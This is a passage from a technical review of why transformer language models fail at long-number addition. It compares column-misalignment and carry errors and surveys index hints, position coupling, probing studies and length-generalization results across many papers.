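The models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, which is evidence against the idea that multi-digit tokens cause misalignment and single-digit tokens would fix it. Bie and colleagues suggest that longer tokens may reduce misalignment, but that mixing token lengths cancels part of the benefit. One possible reason is that a 60-digit number is only 20 tokens long when each token holds three digits, so there are fewer positions to confuse.

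The comparison between models can't settle this, because the models also differ in size, training data and many other ways. The three-digit pattern is better evidence, since it appears within a single model when only the length of the numbers changes. It supports the narrower claim that alignment is harder when an operand ends in a token of a different size.

### Are carry errors independent?

A model might get carries wrong because it has no general rule for them, or because it has a rule that it applies unreliably. Bie and colleagues tested a simple version of the second idea. Suppose a model writes every other digit correctly but gets each close carry wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. For a sum with n close carries,

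$$P(\text{correct answer}) = (1-p)^n$$

and the probability of getting exactly i close carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)^i. If p is 5%, a 20-digit sum with four close carries comes out right 81% of the time, and a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries only 46% of the time.

For the test, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and kept those that the model had answered correctly or got wrong through a close carry error. Because they set p to match the overall error rate, the test depended on where the first error fell. If a model tended to fail at a particular point in the number, the first errors would cluster there.

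The observed pattern was often close to the prediction, most of all for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than predicted on the last close carry, the one nearest the units. A model that had only memorized short sums could hardly write a 75-digit answer whose first wrong digit is at a close carry and off by exactly one. The errors look more like those of a rule that works at every length but with a certain error rate.

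Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reach a different conclusion about independence. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, with the models free to reason before answering. Accuracy on long additions still fell, but a constant error rate per token fitted their data poorly. They propose instead that small errors in attention accumulate over the text until they cross a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q of plausible wrong directions. For q = 2 and numbers of c digits, it reduces to

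$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With r = 0.001, accuracy is above 99.9% at 10 digits, 67% at 30 and 33% at 50. A constant error rate per digit that also gave 67% at 30 digits would give 88% at 10 and 51% at 50. So the threshold account predicts that accuracy stays near-perfect for longer, then falls more steeply.

Both findings can be right. Bie and colleagues held the number of close carries at 15, which keeps the length of the numbers roughly constant, so their test wouldn't detect an increase in p with length. They also looked only at close carries, in replies without written working.

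Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1 on plain addition but failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. When they prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to follow a fixed procedure, splitting each number into a list of digits and working through the lists step by step, its accuracy fitted the formula. They take this as a sign that the model had been using different methods at different lengths. But listing the digits may also have made them easier to align, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

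### What the tests can miss

More than one fault can produce the kind of wrong answer that the misalignment test identifies. If a model overlooks the last digit of the second operand in 555555 + 123456, it calculates 555555 + 12345 = 567900, which has exactly the opening digits that count as a shift of one column. In a longer sum, overlooking almost any digit after the first few has the same effect on the opening digits. Shen and colleagues' network did skip digits as it wrote out its working.

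Losing a whole three-digit token would likewise look like a shift of three columns. In every model except GPT-5, nearly all the shifts moved the second operand too far to the right. Bie and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the habit of writing the longer number first. Lost digits would cause shifts in the same direction if the models lost them mainly from the second operand. Both errors put digits in the wrong columns, but reading from the wrong position is a different problem from skipping a digit.

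Large shifts are also hard to interpret. When the shift is six columns or more, the first six digits of the misaligned sum are usually those of one operand, so an answer that starts as a copy of that operand and then goes wrong counts as misaligned. The 0.002% figure for accidental matches assumes random answers, so it doesn't account for copying. Still, the most common shifts were one and three columns, so copying probably doesn't explain most of the matches.

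The test can also miss misalignments. If a model starts correctly and shifts by a column at the thirtieth digit, its first six digits match the correct sum and the test detects no misalignment. The test also misses a shift when an early carry mistake changes the digits it compares. Some of GPT-5's unexplained errors could be of these kinds.

Each answer also gets only one label, although a model can have both problems, as Shintani's small network did. A model whose errors are mostly misalignment might still have trouble with carries once it could line up the digits.

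### From an error pattern to a mechanism

Even a perfect classification of wrong answers wouldn't show what happens inside the network. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it added three ten-digit numbers. For each column they calculated a "carry potential", which is the sum of the digits to its right, read as decimals. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the carry, 1.

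They hypothesize that the network estimates this potential with some noise and then rounds down. If so, errors should occur mostly when the true value is close to a whole number, and they found this pattern. A curve based on the hypothesis fitted the off-by-one errors well (R² = 0.80) with a noise level of about 0.05. At that level, a potential of 0.95 would produce a false carry about 16% of the time, and a potential of 0.75 almost never.

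Bie and colleagues found the same borderline cases. When a model adds two numbers, a column that totals 9 or 10 gives the next column a potential between 0.9 and 1.1.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether the network had found the right digits, which wrong answers alone don't reveal. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. One probe recovered the last digit of the column's own sum, before any carry, with 98.6% accuracy. They then used probes to correct the model's output. With one probe for the column sum and another for the carry, 86.7% of digits were right. Replacing the carry probe with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column probe with the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%. So in this model, at this length, the weak point was the carry, and the alignment was largely intact.

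But a network doesn't necessarily use everything a probe can read. Wen and colleagues pushed activations from the cluster for "4, with a carry of 1" towards the cluster for "5, with a carry of 2", and the output changed from 4 to 5. They did this in the final layer, where activations already cluster by output digit, so the push may have acted on the choice of digit rather than on the carry.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) set a stricter test. Probes could read carries from Olmo-3-7B, another open model. Dalton then replaced some of its activations with those from a matched problem in which the carry into one column was the opposite. If the network used that information as the school method does, one digit of the answer should change by one and the rest should stay the same. On 64 pairs of problems, one replacement method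 gave the predicted answer in 12.5% of cases for the fully trained model. A simpler method never did. The replacements therefore did not reliably control the answer, even though probes could read the carry. The carry may be spread across the network, or Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places.

An error pattern found in one model's additions may not hold for another model or another task. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 multiplication problems. For Qwen3.5-2B, Wen and colleagues' noise model predicted the errors in two-digit multiplication worse than a flat line would. But in the tens column, 92.7% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, against about 44% by chance. Two other Qwen models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and the Llama and Gemma models didn't show it.

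### Models released in 2026

Bie and colleagues' percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025 that answered without tools and without showing their working, though the prompt couldn't prevent a reasoning model from doing some working in hidden text first. Newer models also lose accuracy on longer numbers, but reasoning makes a large difference. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports exact-match scores for three model families on 44 combinations of numerical task and number format, with separate results for shorter and longer numbers.

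| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, extended reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 was almost as accurate on longer numbers as on shorter ones, though it used about 21 times as many tokens. The survey attributes this to written reasoning giving the model somewhere to line up columns and keep track of carries. That would help with both kinds of error, so the improvement doesn't show which kind was limiting accuracy. The scores also average over much more than addition.

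*LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested multiplication with seven problems, each repeated five times. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that problem in May 2025, but the original answer key contained a rounding error, so the older result isn't a fair comparison.

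The best models of 2026 can therefore do exact calculations that most models could not do a year earlier. No one appears to have published a breakdown of their addition errors like the one for the 2025 models, so it isn't known whether most of their remaining errors come from shifted columns or bad carries.

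## What changes when every digit carries a written label?

A model's wrong answers can show that it lined up the wrong digits, but not how well it would have added the right ones. One way to find out is to write each digit's place value into the text, so the model doesn't have to infer it from position. These labels don't directly help with adding or carrying, so if they raise accuracy on long numbers, alignment was at least part of the problem.

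### Powers of ten in the text

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) tested an early version of this idea in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*. They wrote a power of ten after each digit, with 10e2 for hundreds, 10e1 for tens and 10e0 for units. To compare this format with others, they trained a 220-million-parameter T5 model on only 1,000 addition problems.

| How 832 appears in the text | Accuracy on addition |
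| --- | --- |
| 832 | Zero from five digits on |
| 8 3 2 | Falls to zero at 15 digits |
| 0 8 3 2 (padded to a fixed length) | About 20% at 15 digits |
| eight hundred thirty-two | 40–60% from 5 to 15 digits, fails from 20 |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | Close to 100% up to 15 digits |

Nogueira and colleagues suggest that when only spaces separate the digits, the model has to count the digits to the right of each one to find its place value, which gets harder as numbers get longer. Number words already contain labels such as "hundred" and "thousand", which may be why accuracy with words held steady up to 15 digits.

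These differences depended on training data being scarce. With 10 million training problems, almost every format exceeded 99.9% on sums of up to 30 digits, so a model can learn to align digits without labels at the lengths it trains on.

The paper also reports accurate addition of numbers up to 60 digits long, but those models had trained on numbers up to that length. To test length generalization, Nogueira and colleagues trained models on up to 50 digits and tested them on numbers that mostly had 60. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, got 98.8% right. The 770-million-parameter model got 44.2%, less than the 220-million-parameter model's 86.2%. When the training data stopped at 15 digits, all three scored zero on 20-digit sums.

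Nogueira and colleagues conclude that models can't seem to learn addition rules that are independent of length, but one of their examples points to a narrower fault. A model trained on up to 30 digits was adding 60-digit numbers. It wrote the first 23 labels of its answer correctly, from 10e60 down to 10e38, then wrote 10e27 instead of 10e37 and continued correctly down to 10e0, leaving the answer ten digits too short. The wrong label differs from the right one by a single character, and only the wrong one had occurred in the model's addition training. Nogueira and colleagues saw this skipping across model sizes and training lengths. The model fails to keep the labels in order, which would make the answer wrong even if it could add every column.

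Labels tied to fixed powers of ten have a weakness similar to that of absolute position IDs, because longer numbers need labels the model wasn't trained on.

### Index hints

Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced a different kind of label, the index hint, in the 2023 paper where they proposed the RASP-L conjecture. Index hints are markers written before the digits, and digits with the same place value get the same marker. The sum 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4+a3b7=a9b1, or a5b4+a3b7=b1a9 with the answer reversed. Here a marks the tens and b marks the units.

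The network has to write the markers in the answer as well as the digits. For the reversed version, it can proceed like this:

| Latest token | What the network looks up | What it writes next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| = | The last marker in the question, two places back | b |
| b | The digits that follow the earlier b's, which are 4 and 7 (4 + 7 = 11) | 1 |
| 1 | The marker just before this digit, which is b, and its neighbour in the alphabet | a |
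| a | The digits that follow the earlier a's, which are 5 and 3, plus the carry from the units (5 + 3 + 1 = 9) | 9 |
| 9 | The marker just before this digit, which is also the first marker in the question | End of the answer |

The network can find matching digits by searching for their markers, so it doesn't need to work out how long the numbers are. Without these hints, it would have to calculate a distance such as 2n + 1 and look exactly that far back. The network can search this way even though the markers take up space and put the digits further away. In a sum of two 50-digit numbers, the matching marker in the first operand can be about 100 to 300 tokens back.

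Attention can do this in two steps. First, each token picks up the identity of the token just before it, so the 4 becomes "a 4 that follows a b". This step always looks one place back, however long the numbers are. Second, the query from the latest b matches the tokens that follow a b, which are the 4 and the 7. Attention heads that do the second step are called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes them as heads that, once a text has contained A followed by B, make B more likely after the next A.

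Hattie Zhou and colleagues expected hints to work because transformers readily learn induction heads. Hints make addition resemble the easy version of the group's copying task, because each marker occurs only once in each number.

An ordinary induction head predicts a copy of the token it finds, but here the network must find two digits and add them. Hattie Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L program for hinted addition computes these sums as it reads the second operand. For each digit, it looks up the digit with the same marker in the first operand and stores their sum. At the 7 in the example, it finds the 4 and stores 11. When it writes the answer, it only has to look up one stored sum for each marker. To decide whether to carry, it checks the stored sum for the previous column and the answer digit it has just written.

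The program shows that matching markers is enough to do the whole task, though a trained network may not use the same stages.

### Why the first marker is random

If every problem started with the marker a, a network trained on 40-digit numbers would never encounter the markers needed for the extra columns of a 50-digit sum. Hattie Zhou and colleagues avoid this by taking the markers for each training problem from a random stretch of a longer sequence, so the same sum might appear as a5b4+a3b7 in one problem and as q5r4+q3r7 in another. Over many problems, the network is trained on every marker and learns their order, although no single problem is long enough to use them all.

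Ruoss and colleagues drew random position IDs for the same reason, but their IDs had unpredictable gaps. Here the markers within a problem are always consecutive, so the network can move from one column to the next.

The random start also prevents a marker from having a fixed meaning. In Nogueira and colleagues' format, 10e1 always labels the tens, so a model could learn something specific to the tens. With random markers, r might label the units in one problem and the thousands in another. All the network can learn about r is to match it with other r's and place it between q and s, and both skills apply to numbers of any length.

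The number of markers still limits how long the numbers can be. A later study by a different team, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, used 102 markers, enough for a 100-digit sum with a leading zero but not for a 200-digit one.

### Results with and without hints

Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained six-layer networks from scratch with learned absolute positions, running each maximum training length 20 times from different random starting conditions. Without hints, all 20 runs at every training length up to 45 digits scored about 0% on longer numbers. With hints, networks generalized to random 50-digit sums with the answer in either order.

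The ordinary-order result is more informative because the networks without hints also produced their answers in ordinary order, so reversing the digits can't explain the improvement.

However, a network can do well on random sums without learning to follow long carries. Only about a tenth of the columns in a random sum have digits that add up to exactly 9, so a network that writes the highest digit first can work out the carry for 99.9% of columns from just the next three.

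Hattie Zhou and colleagues therefore also tested the networks on what they call hard carry problems. A carry chain is a run of neighbouring columns through which a carry passes, and a hard carry problem has the longest chain possible for its length. In 381 + 619 = 1000, the units produce a carry, which passes through the tens and the hundreds because both columns add up to 9. When the answer is written in the ordinary order, its first digit depends on the units.

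These are the results for 50-digit sums, all with hints:

| Order of the answer | Training problems | Random sums | Longest carry chains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | Random | Generalizes | No generalization |
| Reversed | Random | Generalizes | Most runs perfect once training goes beyond 40 digits |
| Ordinary | Balanced by carry chain | Generalizes | Generalizes |
| Reversed | Balanced by carry chain | Generalizes | Generalizes |

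The first row separates alignment from carrying. The networks added random 50-digit numbers correctly, so they must have found the right digits. The hard problems were just as long and had the same markers in the same places, so finding the digits was no harder. The networks failed on them because the carries were longer. On exact match alone, this failure would look the same as the failure without hints, though it has a different cause.

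The second row shows one way to fix the carries. In reversed order, the network needs only the previous column to decide whether to carry, so a chain of 50 columns is the same short step repeated 50 times. These networks had trained on random sums, in which long chains are extremely rare, but once they had trained on enough digits, most of them handled the longest chains possible.

The last two rows come from balanced carry sampling. For each training problem, Hattie Zhou and colleagues first chose the length of the carry chain, with every length from zero to the length of the number equally likely. They then chose where to place the chain and picked digits to fit. Networks that wrote the answer in ordinary order therefore trained on many problems in which looking a few columns ahead gave the wrong digit, and they generalized to the hard problems too. So a network can learn long carries in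 ordinary order, but random training problems rarely require it to.

Hints therefore fixed alignment but not carrying, which either reversed answers or better training problems could solve. These experiments don't show that either solution works without hints. Length generalization was also limited, since the hard problems were at most ten digits longer than the longest training problems of the successful networks. When Hattie Zhou and colleagues replaced the learned positions with rotary encoding, the networks generalized less well, even with hints. The position encoding therefore still matters, perhaps because the network needs positions to tell which digit goes with which hint.

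### From 40 digits to 100

Yongchao Zhou and colleagues looked for the best combination of position encoding and data format in 2024. Their recipe has four parts:

- **FIRE** as the position encoding.
- **Randomized position IDs**, to keep the network from relying on the exact positions and distances in its training data.
- **Reversed format**, so that each step depends only on the step before it.
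- **Index hints**, to help the network find the right digits.

They trained a network of 25 million parameters on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs got more than 98% of sums right at 100 digits, 2.5 times the training length. By their count, the earlier work with hints had reached 1.5 times the training length, and three other methods had reached between 1.0 and 1.125 times.

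They then removed or replaced one part at a time. Without hints, networks failed on longer numbers in all four setups tested: FIRE, rotary, no encoding, and Kerple, a relative encoding whose distance penalty grows logarithmically. These networks used reversed answers, so the difficulty of carrying in ordinary order can't explain the failure. The 2023 experiments had compared networks with and without hints only in ordinary order.

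Without hints, models with FIRE or no position encoding did poorly even on 40-digit sums, which were within the training range. Both had done reasonably well within range when the training data stopped at ten digits. One explanation is that a model can learn ten pairs of distances separately but not forty.

Hints supply each digit's place value, but whether the network can use them also depends on how it encodes position. FIRE stayed nearly perfect up to 100 digits in its best run, while the other three encodings visibly lost accuracy beyond 60. The effects of other parts of the recipe also varied with the encoding. Randomized position IDs helped FIRE considerably but made Kerple much worse. Random spacing between characters, the method Shen and colleagues had used, helped rotary and Kerple slightly and harmed the other two.

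The benefit of hints also grew with the length of the training numbers:

| Longest training numbers | Longest numbers the networks generalized to |
| --- | --- |
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

This is surprising if the network matches markers, because matching works the same way at every length. But a network trained on ten-digit sums can fit the data from distances alone, and it may do so even when markers are present. Using the markers can help more at 40 digits, where networks without them had trouble fitting the data. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits both sets of results.

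It might also help explain why *Number Cookbook* (2024), a study of number skills in language models, seems to contradict the finding that hints improve results. The study trained networks of about 100 million parameters and suggests that they came to rely on the hints instead of learning the patterns. It also points out that Yongchao Zhou and colleagues' networks did acceptably without hints when trained on up to ten digits, and that the value of hints may depend on interactions that nobody yet understands.

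Larger networks were not more reliable. With FIRE, a network with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums, outperforming one with 268 million. A network with 2 million parameters became less accurate as the numbers grew, so there seems to be a small minimum size.

### Same training loss, different results

The 98% figure comes from one of ten runs. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained the ten networks on the same data in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and added numbers of up to 40 digits perfectly. On 100-digit sums, the best network was nearly perfect and two scored close to zero.

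The order of the training data mattered too. When Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined three sets of starting weights with five data orders, networks with identical starting weights could end up with very different accuracy on long numbers. Some starting weights did well with every data order. Accuracy on long numbers also fluctuated during training, while accuracy on short numbers stayed the same. Standard methods for stabilizing training helped only a little. In 2021, Nogueira and colleagues had similarly found that changing only the random seed for the training data moved accuracy on longer numbers by 20 to 40 percentage points.

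Even with hints, a model can fit the training data perfectly in several ways, only some of which work on longer numbers, and the training loss doesn't distinguish them. The best of ten runs is good evidence that a transformer can learn to add 100-digit numbers from examples of up to 40 digits, but a poor guide to what a single training run will produce. The median or the full spread would be more useful for that.

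*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied this variation by training the same network with many random seeds. On reversed addition, the results were bimodal, with one cluster of successes, another of failures, and few runs in between. The clusters remained when the study replaced exact match with a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring alone does not explain them. An average can be misleading in such a case, since an average accuracy of 50% might mean that half the networks succeed and half fail.

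One possible reason is that each run either learns the right attention pattern or doesn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten random seeds at each size. Abilities appeared suddenly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns that the task required. For hinted addition, the required pattern would be attention between matching markers. But these were general language models, so applying the finding to networks trained on addition is a guess.

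### What the markers cost

Hints roughly double the length of the text, from about 300 tokens to about 600 for a sum of two 100-digit numbers. Because attention compares each token with every earlier one, Cho and colleagues estimate that training on the longer text can take up to four times the time and memory.

The network also has to write the markers in the answer, and it can get any of them wrong. If it wrote each marker correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, it would get all 101 markers in a 100-digit sum right only about 90% of the time. A wrong marker can do as much damage as a misaligned column, because the network uses it to look up the next pair of digits. Nogueira and colleagues' model lost ten columns this way. The last marker also signals the end of the answer, and stopping too early was the typical error of the 2024 networks without FIRE.

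Whether hints work also depends on the network's design. Cho and colleagues found that one-layer networks couldn't learn addition with hints, and that their training accuracy was close to zero. This may be because the network has to attach each marker to its digit before it can search for the marker, which would normally need another layer. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues found that hints worked only when tokens couldn't attend to later ones. When they let the tokens of the question attend to each other in both directions, the networks consistently failed to generalize to longer numbers.

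Cho and colleagues also tested the method separately. The original code wasn't available, so they wrote their own version and trained six-layer networks on sums of up to 30 digits. They tried hints both with absolute positions that start from a random ID and with no position encoding. Hints improved both setups, but neither generalized beyond 50 digits, and both failed completely from 70 digits on.

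This result is compatible with the jump from 40 digits to 100, though it looks much weaker. Yongchao Zhou and colleagues' networks reached only 45 digits when trained on up to 30. Cho and colleagues didn't test the full recipe, since they didn't use FIRE with randomized position IDs. They also reported the median of their runs, while the 2024 study reported the best.

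## What changes when digits of equal place value share a position number?

Index hints write place value into the text as markers, so the network has to match each marker to its digit and write the markers again in the answer. Position coupling, which Cho and colleagues proposed in May 2024, leaves the text unchanged and gives digits of equal place value the same position ID. The model adds the vector for that ID to the digit's own vector, so the network receives each digit and its ID as one vector.

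### Numbering the columns

With ordinary absolute positions, the tokens of 653+049=2070 have the IDs 1 to 12. With position coupling, they could have these:

| Part of the problem | Tokens | Position IDs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First operand and plus sign | 6 5 3 + | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Second operand and equals sign | 0 4 9 = | 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| Reversed answer | 2 0 7 0 | 8, 7, 6, 5 |

The units have ID 8 in both operands and in the answer, the tens have 7 and the hundreds have 6. The plus and equals signs have no place value and get the next number, 9. The thousands digit of the answer has no matching digit in the operands and gets 5. Markers at the start and end of the problem get 0.

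At the equals sign (ID 9), the network must add the 3 and the 9, which have ID 8. At the answer's 2 (ID 8), it must add the 5 and the 4, which have ID 7. With ordinary positions, the distances to those digits are n + 2 + 2k and 2k + 1, which depend on the column k and the length n. With coupled positions, the digits to add always have an ID one lower than the latest token's.

A short program outside the network assigns the IDs. To do this, it must locate where each number starts and ends, so it does much of the alignment itself. But the IDs don't encode the sum of 5 + 4 or when to carry, so the network still has to learn these from examples.

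### The random start and the ceiling

The 6 at the start of the example is arbitrary. In training, the program picks a new starting ID for every problem so that, as with the random markers in index hints, no ID has a fixed place value.

The random start also ensures that every position vector gets trained. The vectors are learned and have no built-in order, so the network can learn that 57 comes just before 58 only from problems that use both IDs. A sum of two n-digit numbers uses n + 2 consecutive IDs (32 for 30-digit numbers), and over many problems these stretches cover the whole range. Because the IDs within a problem are consecutive, an ID one lower always marks the next column.

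The largest position ID limits the length of the numbers. In their main experiments, Cho and colleagues set it to 202, which allows 200-digit sums at most. Longer sums require a larger limit, chosen before training.

### From 30 digits to 200

For these experiments, Cho and colleagues trained one-layer networks with four attention heads on a million zero-padded sums with reversed answers. Each operand was equally likely to have any length up to the maximum. They ran each experiment eight times and counted a length as solved if the median exact match was above 95%.

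| Longest training numbers | Longest numbers solved | Multiple of training length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 digits | 70 digits | 7 |
| 20 digits | 135 digits | 6.75 |
| 30 digits | 200 digits (the ceiling) | at least 6.7 |
| 40 digits | 200 digits (the ceiling) | at least 5 |

If errors were independent across digits, 95% exact-match accuracy on 200-digit sums would require the network to get each digit right about 99.97% of the time.

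In the same study, networks with ordinary position IDs generalized poorly even though they had the same random starts, padding and reversed answers. The shared IDs are therefore the remaining explanation for the difference.

The gain also appears when the training numbers are short. When Yongchao Zhou and colleagues trained networks on numbers of at most ten digits, index hints didn't help the networks handle longer ones, perhaps because they could still fit the training data by counting tokens. Coupled IDs don't number the tokens, so a network can't use them to get that count.

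These figures are medians, which are more informative than the best of ten runs because at least half the runs did this well. But they depend on how Cho and colleagues chose the network to test. From each run, they took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the network from some point in training) with the lowest loss on 200-digit problems, which the network never trained on. Earlier experiments with hints had found that accuracy on long numbers can fluctuate during training while accuracy on short numbers stays the same. So the results show that at some point in training the network can usually add very long numbers, but not that someone with only short problems could identify the right checkpoint.

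The sevenfold multiple doesn't hold at every scale either. In a separate experiment, a one-layer network reached 500 digits after training on sums of up to 160 digits, but not after training on up to 40 or 80. With a sevenfold multiple, training on up to 80 digits would have been enough to reach 560. However, this network had about 1,000 position vectors to train instead of about 200, and its training settings were different, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

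### Padding, digit order and depth

With shared position IDs, a one-layer network generalized almost perfectly only when the operands were padded with leading zeros and either the answer or every number was reversed. With padding but no reversal, it generalized to some extent. When no number was reversed, it did slightly worse even on lengths within the training range.

Networks with six layers and eight heads did better than the small ones when the numbers had no padding or weren't reversed. Cho and colleagues suggest that those formats require a more complicated procedure, which larger networks learn more easily. But the larger networks did slightly worse in the easiest format, with padding and reversal, than they did without these aids.

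The depth experiments support the same conclusion. Networks with one to five layers, all trained on up to 30 digits, had similar accuracy on longer numbers, but median accuracy was a little lower with six layers. Lack of capacity can't explain the drop, because a six-layer network can do anything a one-layer network can, and the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect at 200 digits. Cho and colleagues hypothesize that deeper networks are more likely to learn shortcuts that work only at the training lengths.

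### A one-layer network that can add

To show that one layer is enough, Cho and colleagues wrote out the weights of a network that adds correctly. It has one layer and two attention heads, and it represents each token as a vector of d numbers. The longest operands it can add have

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits, where the brackets mean rounding down and d is at least 21. For d = 37, this gives 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 digits.

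The formula follows from how the vector is divided. Seventeen of its entries hold the digit, a few flags and some intermediate results. The rest hold two position codes, one for the token's own ID and one for the next higher ID. Each code has P entries, where P is (d − 17)/2 rounded down. Every entry is +1 or −1, so there are 2^P different codes. An n-digit sum uses n + 2 IDs, so n can be at most 2^P − 2.

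To compare two codes, an attention head multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Identical codes score P, and different codes score at most P − 2. The head then multiplies the scores by a constant large enough to give nearly all the weight to the matching tokens. Longer problems contain more non-matching tokens, so they need a larger gap between the scores, but the required gap grows slowly. A gap of ln N + 6 is enough for a text of N tokens, which is about 8.6 for a three-digit sum and 14 for a 1,022-digit sum.

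The two heads attend to different columns. One attends from the latest token to the tokens whose position ID is one lower, which are the two digits to add next. The other attends to the tokens with the same ID as the latest token, which are the two operand digits and the answer digit of the column just finished. It uses these three digits to determine whether there is a carry.

### The carry rule

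Suppose the two operand digits in the finished column add up to s. Let r be the carry into that column and q the carry out of it, each of which is 0 or 1, and let c be the answer digit. By the ordinary rules of addition, s + r = 10q + c, and therefore

$$s - c = 10q - r$$

The difference s − c is 0 or −1 without a carry out and 10 or 9 with one. These pairs are far apart, so the network only has to distinguish large values from small ones to detect a carry out.

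Hattie Zhou and colleagues' RASP-L program also computed the carry by subtracting the answer digit it had just written from the sum of the operand digits. For 5 and 4, the difference is 9 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't, so the network never has to trace a chain of carries back through earlier columns.

For 653 + 049, the network proceeds like this:

| Latest token and its ID | Digits with an ID one lower | Finished column, s − c | Next output |
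| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| = (9) | 3 + 9 = 12 | no column yet, so no carry | 2 |
| 2 (8) | 5 + 4 = 9 | 12 − 2 = 10, carry | 9 + 1 = 10, write 0 |
| 0 (7) | 6 + 0 = 6 | 9 − 0 = 9, carry | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 7 (6) | none | 6 − 7 = −1, no carry | 0 |
| 0 (5) | none | no other token has this ID | end of the answer |

The last row shows how the network determines when to stop. The second head can detect that the final answer digit is the only token with its ID.

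The construction also suggests why padding matters for small networks. In this design, the first attention head averages the digits in a column together with the marker at the start of the problem, which counts as zero. For a column with two digits, the head averages three numbers, and the network multiplies the result by three to recover the sum. If the second operand were 49 instead of 049, the hundreds column would contain only the 6. The head would average 6 and 0 to get 3, and multiplying by three would give 9 instead of 6. A network could correct for this, but it would need a more complicated procedure.

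The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. It also leaves out the normalization layers found in practical transformers, as such proofs usually do. Still, it shows that one layer is enough when the digits are labeled with their place value, so too few layers can't explain failure in that case. The same study proves that no one-layer network can add reliably without any position information.

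### Where trained networks look

Cho and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in a trained network. They trained a one-layer network with two heads on sums of up to five digits and averaged its attention weights over 10,000 six-digit sums. From the equals sign onwards, one head attended to the two digits that the network had to add next. The other attended to the three tokens that determine the carry. These learned patterns closely match those in the construction.

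Attention weights show which tokens a head reads, but not how the network uses them. The later layers could hold something closer to a table than a rule. There are 100 possible pairs of digits to add and 200 possible states of the previous column, so there are at most 20,000 combinations. A network that had memorized the output for each combination would add correctly at any length if its attention kept finding the right five tokens, which would be the hard part of length generalization.

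The evidence comes from one small network, tested on numbers only one digit longer than its training data. Cho and colleagues did not alter the activations to check that each head plays the role its pattern suggests. They do point to some support from Quirke and Barez, who studied a one-layer network trained only on five-digit sums and also found separate heads for adding digits and detecting carries. When the length never changes, each digit is always in the same place, so ordinary positions are enough to find it. The separation between heads therefore doesn't seem to depend on coupled IDs, though coupling may let it carry over to longer numbers.

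### Few tokens, close together

Each answer digit depends on only five earlier tokens, however long the numbers are. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* that depending on few tokens is a large part of why a model can generalize to longer inputs. They prove that an idealized attention model does so under two main conditions. Each prediction must depend on a small, fixed number of tokens, and those tokens must lie within a fixed distance of each other. They also show that generalization can fail if either condition is dropped.

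Addition meets the condition on the number of tokens but not the one on their distance. In a 200-digit sum, the digits the network needs can be about 600 tokens back, but their coupled IDs differ by at most one. Golowich and colleagues prove that with an abstract version of position coupling, the tokens themselves don't need to be close together.

The proof explains in outline why coupling should help, but it doesn't describe an actual addition network. It assumes that the model has effectively unlimited data and that the irrelevant tokens are random and independent, which the paper calls unrealistic. Its definition of coupling also lets only the relevant tokens share IDs, whereas in an addition problem the digits in every column share them. The paper's experiments cover tasks other than addition, and some use a variant in which the transformer predicts the IDs.

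### The same alignment with relative positions

Coupled IDs can also be used in a relative encoding. Cho and colleagues did this with rotary encoding, rotating each query and key according to its coupled ID instead of its place in the text. During training, they also multiplied the angles by a random whole number from 1 to 5 to expose the network to larger rotations. A 12-layer network trained on up to 40 digits generalized much better to lengths up to 100 than it did with ordinary rotary encoding, which failed as soon as the numbers were longer than those in training.

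Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, in *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks*, reached a similar result in June 2024 by changing the layout. They padded every number on the left to a fixed width. With a width of 20, the number 123 gets 17 padding symbols and 4095 gets 16. Digits of equal place value in the two numbers are then always 21 tokens apart.

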